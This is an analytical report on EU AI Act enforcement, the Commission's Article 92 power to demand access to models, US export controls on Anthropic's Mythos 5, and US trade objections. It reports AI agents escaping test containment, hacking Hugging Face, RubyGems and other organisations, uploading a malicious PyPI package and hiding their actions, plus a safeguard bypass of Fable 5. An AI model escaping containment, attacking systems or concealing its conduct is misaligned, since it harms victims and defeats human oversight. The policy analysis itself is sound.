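No provider has yet publicly faced Fernhill's choice. By early December 2026, the European Commission had not announced any access decision under Article 92. The Article does not require it to publish these decisions, so it could have made one without outsiders knowing. But when the Commission described the AI Office's first enforcement actions on 25 November, it mentioned only requests for information. ENISA has been testing two American models since September, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported, but it negotiated that access.

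So far, the AI Office has enforced the rules by asking for documents. Many of its questions concern incidents in which AI models broke out of their developers' tests.

### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment on their own. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

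Ten days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. The same day, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists two more incidents that came to light in September. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) had used a wiki from Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September, researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software for the Ruby programming language.

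The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is separate from the EU's Scientific Panel although Yoshua Bengio sits on both, examined the Hugging Face case in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its simple explanation is that basic cybersecurity practices were missing. A more worrying explanation is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it finds no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents.

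The AI Office would need different evidence for each explanation. It could learn a lot about weak containment from OpenAI's security records and server set-up. Evaluators would have to test the model itself, preferably the version that escaped, to find out whether training had given it unwanted goals.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler did not consider them simple. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

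The title probably comes from EU competition law, where the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a simple request but not for ignoring the request. It has to adopt a formal decision to compel an answer. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request before fining a company for not replying. Article 101 of the Act does not expressly require a second request, so a provider would be unwise to count on one.

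Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the questions to Euractiv in the same week. The AI Office had asked some providers of the most advanced models about three subjects:

- **Security.** It wanted to know how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that this included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported.
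- **Outside evaluation.** It asked how much access companies give to external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders.
- **Monitoring.** It asked how companies keep track of what people do with a model after its release.

Virkkunen listed the same subjects in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, without naming any companies.

The answers about outside evaluators could help the AI Office if it later seeks access to a model. For example, a company that already lets an outside evaluator read its model's raw chain of thought would struggle to argue that the Commission should not see it.

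Euractiv reports that the AI Office separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered its informal questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) presents the requests to dozens of companies as coming after the incidents, although most of these companies may have received only questions about copyright.

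The safety questions went to fewer companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some providers in previous months and had not sent them a request. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, writes that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. On 11 September the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

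This was an odd way to choose. It may have spared the two companies with the most to explain, simply because they were already talking to the regulator. Informal dialogue can be faster and more candid, but a company that leaves something out of an informal answer does not risk a fine under Article 101.

### The formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office had changed its approach by mid-October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

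The European Commission says it asked the companies about all instances in which models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. The request for "all instances" is probably the most important part, because the RubyGems attack became public through outside researchers about four months after it happened. That gave the AI Office good reason to wonder whether the companies had disclosed everything.

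A formal request also gives the AI Office a possible route to a compliance evaluation, which it cannot justify using a company's voluntary documents, however inadequate they are. If the answers to the October requests are just as inadequate, the AI Office will have grounds to evaluate both companies' models.

The requests may also make it easier for the Commission to impose fines. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches all happened before the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August 2026, so a court might not accept a fine for them. An incomplete or misleading answer to a request sent in October would be a new infringement.

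The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The European Commission says the meeting covered loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models (how well people can follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading its chain of thought) and recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build more capable AI. A company would do much of that work with unreleased models, over which the Commission's powers are least certain.

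*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that critics in the EU had complained about the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. The unit responsible had 36 people in late July, according to The Next Web, and Fortune reported a few days later that the AI Office was adding 38. Mätzler also mentions a new lead scientific adviser, who will support model testing and evaluation, and new tools for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable here because a company's staff may know about escapes that the company has not reported.

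### The Commission's warning about recalls

On 11 September, the day the RubyGems attack became public, a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was high time for the providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen, who quotes the remarks from the news agency AFP, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents.

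Four days earlier, the Irish technology lawyer Barry Scannell had told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market and that fines were its strongest power. Article 93 supports Regnier's view, since it lists all three measures, but Scannell is partly right, because the Commission can enforce a request for them only with a fine.

A recall would also do little about a model in testing, because it has no customers. The Commission could threaten the company's other models instead, but better containment would be a more sensible demand. The Commission would first need an evaluation under Article 92 to make that demand as a step against systemic risk. The threat of a recall therefore cannot replace access to the model, at least where the danger arises before release.

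### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Constantin reports that some lawyers conclude the Act does not cover the summer's incidents, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release. They argue that the models escaped while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them, and that no rule in the Act treats a test as a sale because an accident happened.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including the testing done by OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He wants the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it interprets the exemption, and thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covered escaped models.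 In his view, the risk begins when the technology exists, whether or not the public can use it.

Virkkunen sounded more confident in October. According to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), she considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Whether she is right depends on which of several arguments the Court of Justice would accept.

**One of the models may already have been on the market.** The exemption ends when a model goes on the market. MLex describes the models that attacked Hugging Face as unreleased, but Faegre Drinker uses that word only for the more powerful one. If GPT-5.6 Sol was available in the EU when it escaped, the exemption would not cover OpenAI's tests of it. This is the Commission's simplest argument, but it does not apply to the more powerful model.

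Article 2(8) keeps testing in real-world conditions within the scope of the Act, and an agent that breaks into a company's live systems is acting in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. OpenAI presumably did not intend its agent to break into Hugging Face. A court could still decide that a provider should not escape the rules because its containment failed, but it would have to stretch the definition.

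The Commission hinted that internal use may count as placing a model on the market. This argument is fairly strong if a company uses a model to run or build its commercial products, because the Commission's exception for internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. It is weaker if the company only tests the model, because a company that tests a model on its own servers in California has not supplied it to anyone.

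Article 55 includes a duty to assess risks from a model's development, which would lose much of its meaning if the exemption covered everything before release. Companies could answer that the duty applies to models that eventually reach the market, and only requires them to look back at how they developed them.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act could not be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. This is convincing as an aim for the law, since an attack harms its victim whether or not the model responsible was on sale. But a court must also follow the exemption's wording, particularly in a case about fines. The Commission's position is strongest for models already on the market and weakest for a new model in closed tests.

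OpenAI's conduct slightly helps the Commission's case. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that the company had filed an incident report about the Graz wiki, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. However, a company may file such a report as a precaution, without conceding that it had to. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, so the timing could also become an issue. Cornelißen, citing The Next Web, writes that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before confirming it publicly. Regnier would not say when the report arrived.

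### What this means for access to unreleased models

Under Article 92, the Commission can demand access only to models that the Act covers. Stan wrote in August that the Commission could evaluate models before release, but that is true only if one of the broader readings of the Act is right.

Whether the AI Office's powers cover a model in testing also depends on what counts as a new model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as one model. The powers would therefore usually cover an unreleased version of a model already on sale. This reading would also weaken Fernhill's argument that its helpful-only version is a separate model, although Fernhill could still contest it in court.

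| Fernhill's model | Could the Commission demand access? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model on sale in the EU | Yes | The exemption ended when the model went on the market. |
| An unreleased version from the same pre-training run | Probably | The Commission counts both versions as one model. |
| A new model that Fernhill's engineers use to build its commercial products | Possibly | The Commission may treat this internal use as placing the model on the market. |
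| A new model in closed tests | Probably not | Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. |
| A new model that escapes from its test and attacks another company | Disputed | The answer depends on whether an escape ends the exemption. |

Even where the Commission cannot demand access to a company's new model, it can ask about the models the company has already released. Fernhill probably uses the same security team, test environments and monitoring software for both, so the AI Office would learn a good deal from its answers about how it contains the new model, though not about what the new model can do.

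The AI Office could also wait until Fernhill offered the new model in the EU, when the exemption would end and evaluators could examine it. But by then the model might have run inside the company for months, and Fernhill might have retrained it after the escape. Evaluators who wanted to know why it had attacked another company would need the earlier version. The Commission could ask for that version under its one-model approach, if Fernhill had kept a copy.

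## How the EU sought access to Claude Mythos and how a US order interrupted it

The EU was asking for access to Claude Mythos, an American model, months before it could compel anyone to provide it. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and said it could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company did not release the model to the public, but gave a preview version to vetted organisations, most of them American, for defensive work. Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) that this programme, Project Glasswing, grew to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government.

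### The offer to ENISA

European defenders wanted Mythos for the same kind of work, since attackers might soon have something comparable. The Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access without success, while OpenAI offered the EU its own cybersecurity model. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, calling for ENISA to get access to Mythos. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic declined an invitation from Parliament's internal market committee to a public hearing, citing short notice.

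Anthropic may not have felt free to give the EU access. A letter from US Rep. Latta's office cites a 30 April Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed the company's plan to expand access to Mythos.

After a meeting in San Francisco, Anthropic offered ENISA access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, citing Bloomberg, dates the offer to late May and says the two sides then argued for months over the nature and scope of the access.

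They had barely started when, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government intervened against both.

### What the order of 12 June covered

The order, a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Until further notice, it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

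US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered ENISA in Greece, a customer in Lyon, and a French engineer on a temporary visa at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco.

In principle, Anthropic could still apply for licences, but it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The letter also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which cited a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening and left its other models running.

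Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview. Constantin describes ENISA as cut off, but the Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's offer had not yet turned into access, so ENISA probably lost only the promise of it.

The letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement that act. This section allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

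Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it now needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has fairly regularly sent such letters about chip exports to specific customers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce used a provision about military intelligence in a limited set of countries to exclude all foreigners.

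Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned the order in an 18 June letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said section 4817 requires, and whether other models had the same capabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. He said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that "is informed" letters did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

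### The security case and the Commission's reply

Lutnick's letter cited the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no details of the evidence. The fullest public defence of the order came from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and the result amounted to a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused. Kessler later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

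The partner was Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the exploit code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, Chinese intelligence would have gained little from this technique.

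This answer is much more convincing for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, the model ENISA wanted. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that this makes it attractive to attackers. Keeping it from hostile states is a reasonable aim. Commerce also had some reason to doubt that limited distribution was enough, because Reuters had relayed a report in April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

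The administration's motives were less clear. It had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

This case may have merit against China or Russia, but it does not explain why the order covered allied governments. The Commission focused on that point. Its spokesman, Regnier, accepted on 14 June that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). But he said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners", and that the episode further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer, 2026).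 Two days later, Virkkunen said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

The objection is strong. Commerce could have exempted named allied agencies from the start, since it wrote a list of exempt organisations two weeks later. A US official could reply that every additional user increases the risk of a leak, and that ENISA's security would need checking first. That would justify delaying ENISA's access, but hardly putting it under the same rule as the Russian army.

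### How the order ended

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access to the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. All the approved organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

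A further letter on 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after it began. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving either model. Commerce can reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change.

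Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners in the US and abroad. From then on, no licence requirement prevented ENISA from getting access to the model. The remaining delay presumably came from the negotiations over terms, Anthropic's coordination with the US government, or both.

That coordination matters because a government can hold back a model without issuing an order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes another developer's announcement on 26 June, the day of the second letter, that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to take part in a voluntary scheme, showing the government their models up to 30 days before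 release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't take part.

### What ENISA received in September

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. He added that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

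OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. ENISA got Mythos five months after it was first announced and about 15 weeks after Anthropic's offer. The US order was in force for only 18 days of those 15 weeks, so it cannot account for most of the delay. Comparing the two companies is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Astra had already been released, while Mythos 5 had never been generally available.

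Techzine reports that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes and did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, did not get version 5.1 either, according to an unnamed insider. That makes it less likely that Anthropic was singling out the EU.

A single model also quickly becomes less useful for this kind of work. In July, Anthropic's representative told members of the European Parliament to expect competitors' models with similar abilities within months, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. The Commission and ENISA are therefore drafting a blueprint for regular access to advanced models, which includes a secure testing platform. They are developing the platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific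 service, and planned to have it ready by the end of 2026.

### Defending networks and checking the provider

Anthropic and OpenAI gave ENISA access by agreement, not under Article 92 of the AI Act, which gives regulators the ability to examine models. The Next Web wrongly credits Article 55 with that ability and presents ENISA's tests as one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was meant to create.

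ENISA's purpose also differed from that of the AI Office, which would be checking Anthropic. ENISA helps protect European networks and wants a model like Mythos to find flaws before attackers do. For that, it needs the model to work well and has little need to know how Anthropic trained it.

| | ENISA's access to Mythos 5 | An evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The EU's cybersecurity agency | The AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission |
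| Main question | Which flaws in European systems can the model find? | Does the provider comply, and how dangerous is the model? |
| Who sets the terms | Both sides, by negotiation | The Commission, in its access decision |
| If the provider says no | ENISA has to do without | The Commission can impose a fine |

If ENISA found that Mythos 5 could break into a hospital's network unaided, the result would be useful to both the hospital and the AI Office. ENISA could pass it on only if its terms with Anthropic allowed that, and "defensive use" may or may not include helping a regulator build a case. The AI Office could at least cite the result as a reason to investigate.

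The day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models, including Mythos 5, had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The AI Office has reason to find out why the model did that. ENISA may have missed the question, since an agency looking for flaws in European networks has no particular reason to investigate it.

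The Commission could only ask for access to Mythos until 2 August, when it probably gained the power to demand it. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners and might have argued that the model was not on the EU market. But Fable 5 was on sale in Europe from 1 July, and the Commission's one-model approach would probably cover both. The Commission had also said it would seek access to models if necessary, but it has not said whether this helped persuade Anthropic.

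When a company is willing, as OpenAI was, voluntary access is quicker to arrange, and the company's engineers can offer explanations that no decision could force them to give. But the company chooses which version to share and can end access at any time. A company can offer a lot when it wants to. Anthropic has promised the US government that, for models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, US evaluators will get early access to the models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and a significant amount of computing power. ENISA, by contrast, received one restricted model three months after the model's release.

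### How US export law treats access to a model

If the AI Office demands access to an American model, US export law may restrict what the provider can hand over. The law covers goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, this counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

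Even if evaluators inspect the weights on the provider's computers in San Francisco, US law may treat the inspection as an export to Germany or Spain.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the user. Most of the dispute over the June order was about whether customers' access to a model counts as an export.

Weights are the clearest case. Rozenshtein calls them the actual technology item, and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving access to them is probably a release of technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put certain weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. No specific list entry for weights had replaced it by June 2026, which is one reason Commerce had to use a letter.

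BIS's power to restrict API access is much more doubtful. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass the bill if BIS already had this power.

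Commerce could argue that API access reveals the technology indirectly, because a competitor can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of using this technique, called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds the argument unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make API access a deemed export.

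Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory in which some of a model's answers could be technology. A working plan for a cyberattack, for example, might count as information needed to use controlled hacking tools. The theory could justify blocking particular answers, but the June order covered the models as a whole.

No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once foreign users had access again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

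The position for Fernhill would therefore look roughly like this:

| What the Commission demands | Is it an export under the ordinary rules? | What a letter like that of 12 June would change |
|---|---|---|
| API access from Brussels | Probably not | Fernhill would need a licence, unless a court found that Commerce had exceeded its powers |
| Unpublished source code | Yes, even if evaluators read it in San Francisco | Fernhill would need a licence |
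| A copy of the weights | Probably | Fernhill would need a licence |
| Tests in an enclave that hides the weights | Probably not | The same as for API access |

The rules do not cover widely published software, so open-weight models should cause far fewer problems. For other models, hiring an American evaluator would probably not help, because the evaluator would be working for the Commission, which is itself a foreign organisation.

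### When an access decision conflicts with an export order

An order as broad as that of June 2026 would partly reduce the conflict it created. If no European may use a model, the provider has to switch it off in Europe, and the AI Office has less reason to examine it. The conflict would be harder to resolve if an order allowed sales to European customers but restricted what a European regulator needs to examine the model.

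Suppose the access decision of 11 May 2027 requires Fernhill to provide access by 1 June to the helpful-only version of its model, which it never trained to refuse requests. On 18 May, the Commerce Department tells Fernhill it needs a licence before giving any foreign person that version. Fernhill can still sell its ordinary model in Spain, but it cannot comply with the Commission's decision without the licence.

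Fernhill would almost certainly obey the US government first. Its staff and servers are in the United States, where the people responsible could face criminal prosecution, while in the EU the company risks only a fine.

Neither Article 92 nor Article 101 makes an exception for a provider whose own government forbids access, so Fernhill would need more general arguments. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent failures. Fernhill could argue that its failure was neither, since it wanted to comply but could not. The Commission would reply that Fernhill knowingly withheld the model, whatever its reasons.

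EU law also recognises force majeure, which can excuse a company when abnormal and unforeseeable events beyond its control make compliance impossible despite all due care. A government order is beyond Fernhill's control, but such an order is harder to call unforeseeable after June 2026. A company that had not applied for a licence could also hardly claim to have taken all due care.

The Court of Justice faced a similar question in the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988. The Commission had fined foreign producers, including American ones, for fixing prices. The American producers argued that a state should use its powers with moderation when a company faces contradictory orders from two states. The Court did not decide whether international law contains such a rule, because it found no contradiction. US law permitted the producers' export cartel but did not require it. Fernhill's case would be different,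 since US law would forbid what the Commission demanded.

A court would therefore have to decide a new question. It would probably uphold an otherwise lawful access decision, because otherwise any foreign government could exempt its companies from EU supervision by sending a letter. But it might well cancel or sharply reduce the fine if Fernhill had promptly applied for a licence, told the Commission about the obstacle and offered everything it could lawfully provide. Before 1 June, Fernhill should also ask for more time.

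Applying for a licence has drawbacks for the Commission as well. Fernhill would presumably have to tell Commerce who wanted the model and why, so the US government would learn about an investigation that the Commission might prefer to keep confidential. Commerce could also attach conditions, such as barring evaluators of certain nationalities.

The Commission could try to avoid the conflict by choosing a kind of access that US law does not restrict. It could begin with the commercially available model, through an API with the filters off, and have its evaluators look for ways around the trained refusals. It could also ask the US Commerce Department to exempt the AI Office by name. The letter of 26 June exempted a list of organisations, and the quoted wording did not limit such a list to Americans.

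If Commerce refused, the Commission could still ask Fernhill under Article 93 to restrict the model in Europe, on the ground that nobody could check whether it was safe. Fernhill could lawfully comply, since US export law does not require companies to sell abroad. European customers would then lose the model because of a dispute between two governments, much as they did on 12 June.

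## What the US government and American industry object to

The Trump administration attacked the AI Act more than a year before the Commission could use it to demand access to a model. Its public complaints concern the Act as a whole or EU digital law in general, and the US government does not appear to have officially objected to Article 92 itself. The objections to access come from industry. In their comments on the draft Implementing Regulation, BSA and CCIA Europe both argued that the Commission was claiming far too much power.

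### Who objects to what

In April 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission about it. The Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the whole rollout of the AI Act until it had dealt with US concerns, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). The news site PYMNTS adds that the US offered to send technical experts to explain its position.

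The letter is not public, so it may also have included complaints about the outside evaluators that the Code provides for. The EU did not pause the rules for general-purpose models, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI later signed the finished Code. Their signing weakens the claim that the Code was too burdensome, although the letter was about an earlier draft.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) publishes an annual report on foreign trade barriers, the National Trade Estimate. NetChoice (2025), an association of internet companies, praised the 2025 edition for challenging the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act. USTR (2026) sent the 2026 edition to President Trump and Congress on 31 March. *Trump’s Updated “Special Book”*, a critical review by a director of the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that this edition lists the AI Act again (St. Louis, 2026).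 A listing has no legal effect of its own, but St. Louis recalls that Trump waved the 2025 edition when he announced his tariffs.

Trade groups and think tanks send USTR suggestions for the report. CCIA, the parent of CCIA Europe, listed 67 digital trade barriers in the EU and its member states in October 2025, only three of them under AI development. *Key Threats to Digital Trade 2025* (CCIA, 2025) has an entry on the AI Act that criticizes late standards, vague definitions, fines, and disclosures about training data that could expose trade secrets, but does not mention access to models. When CCIA (2026) welcomed USTR's latest report, it highlighted digital taxes, platform rules and limits on cloud services. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, told USTR that the AI Act's costs made it a significant barrier. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Congress that it had "significant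 concerns" about the Act's effect on American businesses.

Most US trade threats over EU digital law have targeted rules other than the AI Act. In August 2025 the EU and the US delayed a joint trade statement because Washington wanted concessions on the Digital Services Act, according to The Sun's *EU-US trade statement delayed over digital rules dispute*. After the Commission fined X under that law, the US Trade Representative accused the EU of discriminating against American service companies, in a warning that named Spotify and Accenture.

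In June 2026, the Washington think tank ITIF (the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation) argued for an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative impose tariffs over foreign practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. Its paper, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), is about the Digital Markets Act rather than the AI Office's access power. The US did open Section 301 investigations covering the EU in 2026, but the accountancy firm BDO (2026) describes their target as excess manufacturing capacity.

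| Objection | Target | Does it concern access to models? |
|---|---|---|
| US letter of April 2025 | The draft Code of Practice and the AI Act's timetable | Unknown, since the letter is not public |
| USTR's trade-barrier reports of 2025 and 2026 | The AI Act, among many other laws | Published summaries do not mention it |
| USTR's warning after the fine on X | Lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives | No |
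| CCIA's list of October 2025 | The AI Act's costs, fines and rules on training data | No |
| ITIF's case for a trade investigation | The Digital Markets Act | No |
| Comments by BSA and CCIA Europe on the March 2026 draft | The Implementing Regulation | Yes |

In a June 2026 letter about access to American models, members of Congress questioned the Commerce Department's export order, not the EU's powers.

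The US government may have good reason not to object to Article 92. It wants its own evaluators to have early access to the same models, and Anthropic has promised to provide it. A US official who argued that no government should inspect a company's model would undermine that arrangement.

### Whether the rules discriminate against American companies

The rules for the most advanced models fall mainly on American companies. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, ITIF, September 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that 12 developers, seven of them American and one European, have probably trained models above the AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk. American chatbots also receive more than 95% of Europe's chatbot traffic.

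Nagrath thinks the fines make this imbalance worse, because the maximum depends on a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft's revenue in the 2025 fiscal year was $281.7 billion, but it projected annual revenue of $13 billion from AI. The maximum fine for refusing access to a model is 3% of turnover, or about $8.5 billion for Microsoft, which is around 65% of the projected AI revenue. Nagrath quotes a maximum of 7%, but that figure applies to banned uses of AI.

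The EU's standard answer, quoted in *Bursting AI bubble may be EU's "secret weapon" in clash with Trump*, is that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies operating in the EU". The compute threshold does not depend on nationality. Mistral, presumably the one European developer in Epoch AI's count, has the same duties as OpenAI for a model above the threshold. DeepSeek and Alibaba also have those duties if they offer such a model in the EU. A large European company would also face fines based on its worldwide turnover.

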